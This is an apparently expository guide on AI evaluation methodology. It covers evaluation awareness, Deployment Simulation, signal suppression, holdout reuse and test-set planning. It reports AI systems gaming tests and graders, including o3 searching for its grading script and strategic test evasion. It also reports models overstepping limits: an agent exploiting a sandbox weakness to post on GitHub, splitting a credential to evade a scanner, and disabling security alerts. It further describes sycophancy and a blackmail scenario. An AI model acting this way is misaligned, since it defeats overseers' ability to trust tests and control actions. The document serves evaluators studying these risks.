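Claude Opus 4.6 did the third of these in two BrowseComp runs, which *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* describes.

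### More realistic tests

If a model can't tell a test from real work, its reaction to tests doesn't matter. Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from transcripts of real internal work and runs them on realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Ivanov says he made his LURE alignment tests indistinguishable from real usage data.

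Such a claim holds only for the models it has been checked on. OpenAI warns that newer models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, invented data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour, so a scenario that fooled one generation may not fool the next. Evaluators have to repeat the check with each new model and include some real conversations to measure false alarms. Anthropic admits that models may recognise tests more often than its imperfect measures of awareness can detect.

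More realistic tests can't help with a model that assumes it is being tested until it has proof otherwise. Such a model would behave well in every realistic scenario and misbehave only when it was sure that its actions were real. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) propose making real use look more like a test instead, so that the model is never sure its actions are real. In the formula, this raises r towards q. Nobody has shown that it works, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest a risk. If models respect warnings less when they think they are being tested, hints of testing in a product could make them behave worse with real users.

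Misread scenarios are easier to fix. When the reasoning shows that models misunderstand a scenario's purpose, evaluators can rewrite the scenario so that a warning no longer looks like an attack. They can state the purpose outright in a test of ability, where they want the model's best effort. But if they did so in a test of how a model behaves when left to itself, the test would no longer measure that behaviour.

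### Deployment Simulation

Instead of inventing realistic conversations, a developer can reuse real ones. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI described this method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
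3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count each known kind of misbehaviour and publish the rate as a forecast for real use.
5. After release, measure the real rates in the same way and compare them with the forecast.

The new model finds few signs of a test because a real person wrote the user's side of the conversation. When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 labelled similar shares of simulated and real conversations as tests (5.1% and 5.4%). Rates of metagaming were also close, at 0.08% of simulated conversations and 0.12% of real ones.

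The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real figures. Across that release and two earlier ones, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts in 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half between one model and the next. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of those cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

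A much simpler forecast, which assumed that nothing had changed since the previous model, did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than the simulation for nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the simulation's average score was no better. This is partly because many rates had barely changed. The simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 cases where the rate had changed more than slightly, which are also the cases that matter most for a release.

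The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

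Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and contact other services. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The researchers therefore had another AI model invent the responses of the agent's tools, using the original records, a copy of the code and a database of past responses. When a model was asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the records, code and database, the figure was 11.6%. OpenAI still warns that inconsistencies in invented responses can reveal that a session is simulated.

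Rare disasters are mostly out of reach. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

of containing even one case. A 95% chance would take about 30 million conversations. Old conversations also contain few requests that use a new model's new abilities, and everyday use reveals little about hidden dangerous ones, so the method can't replace tests that try to bring those out.

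Outsiders can't get OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. They correctly predicted the better of two models 64% of the time. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check of a developer's forecast.

### Suppressing the internal signal

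A developer can keep a test scenario that the model recognises but interfere with the model's ability to recognise it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that a manager who planned to shut it down was hiding an affair. Without intervention, the model never blackmailed the manager, but internal signals for "fake" and "invented" were active before it began to answer. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the model threatened to expose the manager in some runs. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, a Russian news report, describes the study.

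This is strong evidence that the good behaviour depended partly on the model treating the scenario as fiction. But the model may simply not have taken a choice about an imaginary manager seriously, so the result doesn't show that it was putting on an act for the evaluator. The difference matters less for a release decision, because real users have real managers and the good behaviour may not carry over to them under either explanation.

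Suppression can also damage the model. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations hard in one direction, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some settings, so a change in behaviour might come from general confusion. The evaluator should run each scenario three times: normally, with the signal suppressed, and with an equally strong change in a random direction. If only the run with the signal suppressed differs, confusion is unlikely to be the cause. If nothing differs, the model may be consistent, or the evaluator may have found the wrong signal or suppressed only part of it.

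This method requires access to a model's internals, and O'Brien recommends that the US government's AI testing centre develop standards for giving outside evaluators that access.

### Watching the model after release

Real use is the only setting where a model is usually wrong to suspect a test. Developers can monitor real use in stages, starting with their own staff. OpenAI found a problem this way that a test designer might never have thought of. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it applied the instruction to them too.

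Monitoring can also miss rare failures. If a perfect monitor finds no cases in n conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After a million clean conversations, the rate could still be three per million, or 300 cases a day for a product with 100 million daily conversations. If the monitor misses half of all cases, this limit doubles. OpenAI adds that safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next, and that changes in users and tasks make models hard to compare.

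Monitors that rely on the model's reasoning may be getting weaker. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading them in some tests and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Monitoring can also only limit harm that has already begun. A developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a downloadable model needs better evidence before release.

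OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which repeatedly change the scenario to find a version that makes a model misbehave. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Because the auditors look for the worst case, their results show what a model can do wrong but not how often it will.

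### When a model stops mentioning tests

If a model says less often that it is being tested, that is good news when the tests have become more realistic and it recognises fewer of them. If it recognises as many as before and no longer says so, the evaluator has lost a warning sign and the problem remains. Opus 4.6 is closer to the second case, since it identified more evaluations than its predecessor but voiced its suspicions less often. This need not be concealment, because a model may leave out a thought that has become routine, or training may have shortened its reasoning.

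The rate can also change because a model words things differently. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, made about 30% more comments about being in an evaluation than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals and a new way of phrasing them, according to a page of notes on the model, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*.

The evaluator can find out which explanation applies by repeating the other measurements on the same transcripts. If the model also does worse when asked to pick out the tests, and the internal signal has weakened, the tests have probably become more convincing. If only the remarks have disappeared, the evaluator should treat the model as no less aware than before. Developers can spoil this comparison by training models not to mention tests, which makes the remarks rarer without reducing the models' ability to recognise tests.

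### What a release report should state

A reader needs enough information to estimate how far recognition could have moved the result, and in which direction. For each important test of behaviour, the report should give:

1. **The rate of recognition in the test and in real conversations**, measured in the same way. The gap between the two matters more than either rate.
2. **The method.** "43% aware" could refer to answers to a direct question, remarks in the reasoning or internal signals, and the report should quote the exact definition and cut-off.
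3. **What the model thought the test was for**, with separate results for correct and mistaken guesses.
4. **The effect on behaviour**, from matched runs with and without the sign of a test, including its direction and margin of error. If nobody has measured it, the report should say so.
5. **The least favourable credible result.** If a model cheats in 7% of runs when told about a test and 34% otherwise, the release decision should rest on the 34%.
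6. **A forecast of the rate in real use**, with a date for publishing the comparison.
7. **The other evidence behind the decision**, and which failures it would probably have missed.

Some tests will produce no usable result. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model had so often talked about being tested that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. A release report should record such a test as inconclusive, and the developer should not count it as a pass.

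## Using evaluation results to improve a model without spoiling them

A developer whose model cheats in 34% of test runs will want to fix the model as well as report the number. But once the developer has used a test to change the model, the next score on that test is weaker evidence, because the change may have made the model more honest or only taught it how the test works.

### How a result gets back into a model

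The most direct route is to train the model on the test's own scenarios, or on others with similar stories and temptations. The model may learn to resist temptation in general, or it may learn only to refuse when office emails reveal a guilty secret and it has a chance to delete files, which is of little use in ordinary work.

A team can also use the test only to choose between versions of a model, without changing the training data. This feeds back far less information than training on the test scenarios. Choosing one of eight versions conveys at most as much information as three yes-or-no answers (2³ = 8), whereas training on 1,000 scenarios passes on the details of all of them. But the information accumulates, and a team that makes such a choice every week could build as many as 156 of these answers into its model in a year.

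Turning real incidents into tests feeds results back more slowly. Each test gives fresh evidence the first time the team runs it, and less each time after that. These tests also cover only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. OpenAI warns that repeating this process may favour models that misbehave only where they don't expect to be monitored.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic published a safety report, *System Card* (2025), when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The report describes an automated audit in which one AI model acted out about 400 scenario ideas and another judged how Sonnet 4.5 behaved. On the main measure of misaligned behaviour, Sonnet 4.5 did more than 50% better than Claude Sonnet 4, the company's previous best.

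In about 13% of transcripts, it also refused or remarked that something looked like a test or a trick. When a simulated user kept announcing a strong political opinion and then switching sides, the model replied that people don't change their minds like that and that it thought it was being tested. Anthropic then had another AI model reject the auditor's least realistic messages. This reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%.

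The UK's AI Security Institute found that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation, unprompted, 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when the institute directly asked the models to distinguish tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors. It may have become more likely to mention that it might be in a test without getting better at recognizing tests. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested.

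To find out how much awareness mattered, Anthropic compared the final model with a snapshot from earlier in training. The researchers looked at features, patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable idea. On tests for misalignment, features for fake, fictional and machine-generated material had grown stronger during training. On ordinary documents, features had hardly changed. The researchers then suppressed 14 signals that might support awareness and ran the tests again:

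| Test | Runs in which the model mentioned a test | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with a signal suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of runs on the first test and over 40% on the second. If suppression removed awareness and changed nothing else, awareness would explain as much as 8 or 9 of the 11 points of improvement on the first test, but only a small part of the improvement on the second.

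These estimates could be too high or too low. The 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, so selection inflates it, as it does when a developer reports only its best leaderboard entry. In one transcript, the altered model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about whether it should, so the intervention may have impaired its judgement. Suppressing ten random features produced no misbehaviour, which makes general damage a less likely explanation. If the suppression was incomplete, the true effect would be larger.

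There is good evidence that Sonnet 4.5 had improved on earlier models and was not just hiding worse behaviour. Even under the most effective suppression, it misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 on these tests. In the automated audits, no suppressed version behaved worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. The earlier snapshot was more easily pushed into misbehaviour than the final model, and in some cases behaved worse than Sonnet 4, so later training had improved the model in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. Small pilot deployments also gave no sign of a sudden change in behaviour outside the tests.

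### Whether test-like training was the cause

Anthropic did not fully understand where the behaviour came from, but expected a connection with its safety training, which had grown to cover behaviours broadly similar to those in the tests. In October 2025, Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went further, arguing that training on alignment tests seemed to have caused the gaming, and that the gaming seriously undermined the results. Training could plausibly have this effect, because a model rewarded for refusing many contrived temptations can learn to refuse whenever a scenario seems contrived.

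Anthropic's next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, offers a partial check. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts resembling "honeypots", scenarios that deliberately offer a chance of serious misbehaviour, but it did not train Opus 4.5 on them. It removed suspect material but added nothing to discourage awareness of being tested. An early snapshot of Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 had, but by the end of training the model mentioned them about as often. Anthropic suspects that this is partly because it trained the model to think about why a user is making a request, and one possible reason is to test the model.

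Test awareness seemed to affect Opus 4.5's behaviour less. Suppressing the signals increased misbehaviour only slightly, and only in a few settings, while random changes sometimes had effects of a similar size. The two studies used somewhat different signals and tests, so the comparison is loose, but it still supports a narrower version of Pan and Greenblatt's claim. Test-like training probably strengthened the link between recognising a test and behaving well, but removing that training did not stop the model from recognising tests.

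Anthropic also stopped relying on its honeypot scenarios as the main evidence about this kind of misbehaviour, because they prompted so much awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Awareness that grows without alignment tests

OpenAI saw o3 become more aware of being tested during a stage of training that contained no alignment tests. This stage came before any safety training and used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities. When OpenAI ran snapshots from this stage on alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On tests of ability, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming, the broader habit of reasoning about graders and oversight, increased on both kinds of test.

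The model increasingly wrote about what would earn "reward", and used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking its work. It also acted on these thoughts. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes the model regularly searching its files for the script that would grade it. Longer reasoning cannot fully explain the increase in metagaming, because metagaming also rose in a task where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

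A model often scores better when it works out what the grader will reward, so reinforcement learning encourages this reasoning. The reasoning does not necessarily improve the model's behavior. One test tempted o3 to give a safety board false copies of its survey answers. Over the course of reinforcement learning, the model reasoned more and more about oversight in this test, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

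Hobbhahn thinks evaluation awareness came mostly from alignment training in Sonnet 4.5 and from capabilities training in o3. If so, a team can't prevent it just by keeping alignment tests out of the training data.

#### Training against covert actions

OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 against only one type of covert behaviour and measured the effect on 26 evaluations. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, while the share of runs in which it voiced awareness of being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. For the smaller o4-mini, covert actions fell from 8.7% to 0.3%, and voiced awareness rose from 0.9% to 5.5%.

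The share of o3 runs that mentioned being tested rose by 2.2 percentage points, while the share with covert actions fell by 12.6 points. Even if every additional run that mentioned testing would otherwise have included a covert action, those runs would account for only about a sixth of the improvement. Unstated suspicions of being tested could account for more, but nobody knows how many there were.

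The researchers had removed examples that mentioned tests from the initial training data. Hobbhahn says awareness of being tested rose anyway, even though the training run was very small. He worries that any remedy might make awareness less visible without making it less common.

The released version of o3 gives grounds for that worry. In a task that tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

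### Chasing user ratings with GPT-4o

An evaluation result can spoil a model even if no test scenario enters its training. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The ratings were a sensible source of information, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to a better one that doesn't, and training on their ratings amplifies that preference.

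Before release, OpenAI's regular behaviour tests had raised no concerns, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of them. The A/B tests were unlikely to expose the model's flattery, because they measured the same user approval that training had just increased. A team needs at least one check on a quality that the reward does not measure, such as whether the model corrects a user who is confidently wrong. OpenAI's planned fixes included training the model away from flattery, widening its evaluations, and letting more users test models before release.

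### Tests built from real incidents

OpenAI's experience with another model suggests that feedback can also work well. In 2026, the company gave some staff access to an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes misbehaviour that the company's existing tests had missed.

The company had told the model to post the results of one task only on Slack, but the task's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole credential.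 Tests that judged single actions had missed the problem because each step looked harmless.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents. It found that improving the model's results on them "led to safer behavior once deployed in production". Tests built from incidents have the advantage that they need not look contrived, because they come from the work the model actually does, at its actual length.

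OpenAI makes this claim in one sentence, though, and gives no figures for it. The company also added a monitor that watches a whole session and can pause it, gave users more control, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, after noticing that its models became worse at this. Any of these changes could have made real use safer. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and missed only minor cases, but this tested the safeguards, not the incident-based training. In the first weeks after access resumed, the company saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

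A fairer trial would hold some incidents back. With 40 incidents, a team could use 20 to improve the model, then test it once on the other 20. If it improved only on the first 20, it would have learned those particular incidents. The team would also need to run the second 20 in a closed environment with the monitor switched off, to see what the model does when nothing stops it.

### Rejecting a model or retraining it

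How a team responds to a failed test matters as much as the test itself. Suppose a company trains 1,000 models and 100 of them are bad. Its test catches 80% of the bad models and passes all the good ones.

If the company rejects every model that fails, it discards 80 and keeps 920, of which 20 are bad, or 2.2%. Suppose it instead retrains the 80 until they pass, and this fixes half of them but leaves the other half with a fault the test no longer detects. All 1,000 models then pass, and 60 are bad, or 6%. The company has 80 more models to use, but a model that passes is nearly three times as likely to be bad.

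In general, let b be the share of bad models, s the share of those that the test catches, and c the share of caught models that retraining really cures. The proportion of bad models among those that pass is then

b(1 − s) / (1 − bs) after rejection, and b(1 − sc) after retraining.

With these numbers, retraining would have to fix about 98% of the models it was applied to in order to match rejection. That is possible when the team understands the cause, for example when a faulty grader has been rewarding the bad behaviour and the team repairs the grader. It is much less likely when the team only penalises the model for failing the test.

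Retraining can work if it is followed by a fresh test. If a second test also catches 80% of the 60 bad models, 12 remain among 952, or 1.3%, which is a lower share than rejection with one test leaves. But if the 40 models that learned to hide also pass the second test, it catches only 16 of the other 20, leaving 44 bad models among 984, or 4.5%. The second test therefore has to differ enough from the first that it lacks whatever the models learned to recognise.

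Rejecting models that fail a test helps only if the company's attempts differ enough for some of them to be good. Suppose a training recipe always produces bad models, each with a 20% chance of passing the test. A team that keeps retrying the recipe will get a pass after five attempts on average, and has an 89% chance of at least one pass in ten attempts. A team that rejects a model should therefore change something that plausibly caused the failure before it tries again, and should count its attempts.

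Most companies can't afford to throw away a leading model, but they can return to an earlier snapshot, remove the data they suspect and train again from there. Anthropic did part of this between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, when it removed test-like material from its training data.

### Using one test set many times

Using test scores to choose between versions of a model is safer than training on the test, but a team that does it hundreds of times will also start to fit the model to the test. This happens faster when earlier scores influence what the team tries next.

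If a team fixes k models in advance and scores them all on n questions, then with 95% confidence every score is within

√(ln(40k) / 2n)

of the truth. On 1,000 questions this is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 6.4 for 100 models and 8.0 for 10,000. Even heavy use does little damage.

The bound fails when the team learns from each score. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team that knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sheets of random answers. The best sheet will probably score about 54%. The team can do better by flipping every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which makes them slightly better than chance on this test, and then taking a majority vote across all the sheets on each question. The combined sheet scores about 60%. With 500 random sheets it would score about 71%, but it would still score 50% on new questions. The error now grows roughly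 with √(k/n) instead of √(ln k/n).

A team that merges every small change that raises the score is doing something similar to submitting random answers. Researchers published two well-known defences against this in 2015.

#### The reusable holdout

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed putting a program between the team and the held-out test. The team also has a second set of questions that it can use freely. Each time the team asks for a score, the program compares the results on the two sets. If they differ by no more than a threshold, it returns the score on the second set, which the team could have worked out for itself. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit.

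Little information leaks, because the program reveals something about the held-out questions mainly when the team has started to overfit. To keep every answer within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β, the held-out set needs a number of questions proportional to about

√B · ln(m/β) / τ²,

leaving out a smaller logarithmic factor. Here m is the number of scores the team asks for and B is the budget for disagreements. At 95% confidence, going from 100 requests to 10,000 increases the required size by a factor of only about 1.6. Allowing four times as many disagreements doubles it.

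Dwork and colleagues showed this on random data, where no method could truly do better than 50%. An analyst who used an ordinary held-out set to help choose 500 of 10,000 variables appeared to get 63% right. With a reusable held-out set, the analyst saw the correct figure of about 50%.

This works well with language models only if the free set is not training data. A model that has memorised its training questions will score far higher on them than on other questions, so each comparison will use up some of the budget. A team should use two sets kept out of training, one for everyday work and one queried only through the program.

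#### The Ladder

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's method, the Ladder, needs only one set. It reports a new best score, rounded to the nearest step η, only when a submission beats the old best by at least η. Otherwise the team learns only that it has not improved enough. If the team submits the 100 random sheets to a Ladder that starts at 50% and has a step of 5 points, there is about a 93% chance that none of them beats the starting score by enough to be reported. The trick then fails because the team can't tell which sheets to reverse.

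The error bound follows from counting what the team could have learned. A score can climb at most 1/η steps, so k submissions can produce only a limited number of different histories of announcements. Requiring the test to be accurate for all of them gives an error of about √(ln(k/η) / ηn), to which rounding adds about η. Small steps leak more and large ones blur the score. The best compromise has an error of the order of

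(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3).

With 1,000 submissions and a constant factor of 1, this error bound is about 12 percentage points for 10,000 questions and 24 for 1,000. Halving the error takes about eight times as many questions. These guarantees hold even for the worst possible team, and an ordinary one will do much less damage, but they are too weak to certify a two-point improvement on the few hundred questions in a typical test of AI agents.

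#### Evidence that reuse often does little harm

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues examined how years of reuse had affected two popular image-classification benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They collected new test images for each, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

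Recht and colleagues concluded that models scored lower on the new images because those images were slightly harder, not because researchers had reused the old test. The rankings hardly changed, and models that had gained a point on the old images gained on average at least a point on the new ones. If researchers had been overfitting to the old test, the later models should have kept less of their lead.

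This is strong evidence that choosing between models on a large public test can be fairly harmless, and frequent use alone is not a reason to discard a good test. The evidence applies less to the cases earlier in this section. ImageNet's standard test set has 50,000 images, whereas Anthropic's set of invented temptations has 100 prompts. Kentucky's teachers in effect trained their pupils on questions similar to the test's, while the image researchers mostly used their test to compare designs and did not train on similar images. Image classifiers also can't reason about what a grader wants, as language models can.

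### Working rules for a development team

1. **Divide the scenarios before anyone sees a result.** One part is for training, one for everyday choices and one stays in reserve. Divide by type of scenario, because 50 rewordings of the same blackmail story will leak across the line if half of them go into training.
2. **Make the reserve large enough to show a gap.** Suppose a model passes 90% of the everyday questions and 80% of the reserved ones. With 50 questions in each part, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the gap may be chance. With 200 in each, it is about 3.5, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.
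3. **Log every use.** The log should record who scored which version and what the team changed as a result, including the versions it dropped. For the reserve, somebody outside the team should run the test and return only a pass or a fail, or a score in coarse steps.
4. **After a failure, look for the cause before choosing a remedy.** If the team finds a bad grader or bad data, it can repair that and retrain from an earlier snapshot. If it can't find the cause, it should reject the version. It should judge the repaired model on a different kind of test from the one that exposed the problem.
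5. **Don't train away the warning signs.** OpenAI cautions that training against a model's written reasoning, or against probes of its internal activity, may teach it to avoid detection. Remarks about tests are embarrassing in a release report, but they are cheap evidence and the team should leave them alone.
6. **Measure awareness before and after each round of safety training.** If misbehaviour falls while awareness rises, the team should rerun the test with awareness suppressed, or on transcripts of real work, before it counts the improvement.
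7. **Split incidents too.** Half can become tests to work on at once. The rest wait until the team thinks the problem is solved, and after one use they join the first half.
8. **Give user ratings a counterweight.** Before a launch, the team should name a quality that ratings tend to damage, such as willingness to disagree, and set a minimum score for it that good ratings can't override.

The main drawback of keeping a reserve is that it holds back good scenarios the team could use to improve the model today. A small team can start by reserving scenarios only for the failures that would be most serious to miss.

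## Planning one set of tests for all three uses

A development team can check its own improvements by holding back some scenarios. An evaluator whose tests also rank models and decide releases has a harder problem, because the three uses interfere with one another.

A test that has guided training can't also give independent evidence for release. A published ranking test also loses its independence, though more slowly, because developers study it to improve their rank and its questions end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in the prompt. Giving those questions zero credit changed the models' ranking.

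The uses also need different amounts of feedback. A team repairing a model wants to know which tasks the model failed and why, but a release test loses its value if the developer learns those details. A developer may also want a high programming score for a ranking but a low one for a release decision, and it can try to get both if it can tell which test is which.

### Asking how the tested party will respond

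*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should design tests by working out how the tested party will respond. The paper is mainly concerned with AI systems that understand their situation, but several of its examples involve companies. In one, HP's printers accepted other firms' ink cartridges during testing and began rejecting them months later, after a firmware update.

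They illustrate the argument with a coding assistant that goes through 1,000 tests and then 10,000 real uses. There is a 50% chance that it is misaligned, which here means that it wants to put security flaws into real code. The company deploys it only if it passes every test. The table shows how much a clean record is worth under different assumptions:

| Assumption about a misaligned AI | What it does | Chance that an AI which passed is misaligned | Flaws it then causes |
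|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't adapt to testing | Inserts a flaw in 1% of all tasks | Under 1 in 20,000 | 100 |
| It always recognises tests | Behaves in tests, then inserts flaws | 50% | 10,000 |
| It can't tell tests from real use | Inserts a flaw in about 1 task in 1,000 | 27% | 10 |
| It is certain of real use 1% of the time | Inserts flaws only when certain | 50% | 100 |

In the third case, the AI chooses the rate p that maximises (1 − p)^1,000 · p, the chance of passing multiplied by the flaws it can cause afterwards. The best rate is 1/1,001, which gives it a 37% chance of passing, so testing catches most misaligned systems and restrains the rest. In the last case, where the 1% is an invented figure, more tests achieve nothing because the AI waits for an unmistakable sign of real use.

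These numbers depend heavily on what the AI wants. The third row assumes it gets no value from doing honest work after deployment. If it valued honest work even a thousandth as much as inserting a flaw, its best policy would be never to insert one. If it disliked honest work as much as it liked inserting flaws, it would insert them about half the time, and the first few tests would catch it.

Rejecting a model after one failure is also unrealistic. A well-meaning model that makes one mistake per 1,000 tasks on average would fail at least one of the 1,000 tests 63% of the time. But if a company tolerates occasional mistakes, a misaligned model can disguise its flaws as accidents.

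It is also doubtful that current models pursue goals this consistently. Some hardly react to stated consequences, and OpenAI found that models often misread what a test was for. Kovařík and colleagues reply that a system can defeat a test without planning to. In one experiment, researchers checked the copying rate of digital organisms at particular times to try to keep them from copying themselves quickly. The organisms evolved to copy slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time.

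Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating conclusions about such a simple model as conclusions about reality. Their argument is more useful as a reason to ask, before fixing any rule, what a developer or AI model that knew the rule would do. Asking this doesn't require believing that current AI models scheme.

### A plan for 1,000 tasks

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 comparable programming tasks and splits them at random, keeping near-copies of a task together.

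| | Development | Ranking | Sealed for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Who sees them | The developer's staff | The ranking's operator | The holder and a few reviewers under a confidentiality agreement |
| Feedback to the developer | Every result, with transcripts | One rounded score per released model | Pass or fail, and the general kind of failure |
| When they move down | When newer tasks arrive, the oldest retire | After a year, or on signs of a leak | After a failure the developer acts on, after five release decisions, or on signs of a leak |

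Tasks move only to less demanding uses. When the evaluator retires the sealed tasks, they become the ranking tasks, the old ranking tasks go to the development team, and the evaluator seals 300 new tasks. The limit of five decisions is a judgement. It restricts how much information reaches the developer, because repeated use makes even a secret test less reliable and private questions can leak through the computers that run the model.

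*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, already works much like this. It has a private part for ranking, a public part for development, and a reserve of 672 questions to replace the private part if it leaks. Writing the reserve at the start helps keep it as difficult as the part it would replace.

Secrecy also has to cover file names and settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a private biology test in which the model had to find the working proteins among five candidates without knowing how many worked. Some trial versions of the model worked out the number from a setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

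The evaluator should write down the pass mark before testing starts. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, set a pass mark of 90% in July 2026 and raised it to 95% in September, after some results were known. The paper disclosed the change, but readers can't be sure that the results didn't influence it. Its decision rule is worth copying because it compares the pass mark with the whole margin of error around the score, so that a single question can't decide the outcome.

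### Reading the gap

Suppose a model solves 82% of the development tasks and 74% of the sealed ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.82 × 0.18/400 + 0.74 × 0.26/300) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. The gap of 8 points is 2.5 times as large, and chance alone would produce one of that size only about 1% of the time. The 95% margin of error runs from about 2 to 14 points. The evaluator has good reason to suspect overfitting, much as the gap between Kentucky's state test and the national one exposed inflated gains.

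The calculation treats every task as independent. If the tasks come in families of five, and results within a family are correlated at 0.2, the standard error rises to about 4.3 points. The same gap is then on the borderline of what chance could explain.

The sealed tasks may also be harder, so the evaluator should check whether other models show a similar gap. On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well agents use software tools, nearly every model did better on the 500 public tasks than on the 500 private ones. The gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source ones, and the paper treats it as a reason to investigate further, not as evidence of contamination. On *AusClinBench*, models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions. If other models in the invented example have a gap of 5 points, only 3 of the 8 points are specific to this model.

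A gap that remains after these checks doesn't prove intent. The developer may have trained on the tasks by accident, or kept the best-scoring versions in good faith. In a test for a dangerous ability, the model or its developer may also have held back on the sealed tasks. The evaluator can make holding back harder by shuffling both parts into one run with the same tools and instructions. Until somebody explains the gap, a ranking or a test of safe behaviour should rely on the lower score, and a decision about a dangerous ability on the higher one.

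A developer that knows about the comparison could train its model to fail a few development tasks, which would close the gap without making the sealed score any more trustworthy. A small gap is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct than a large gap is of a problem.

### What the comparison misses

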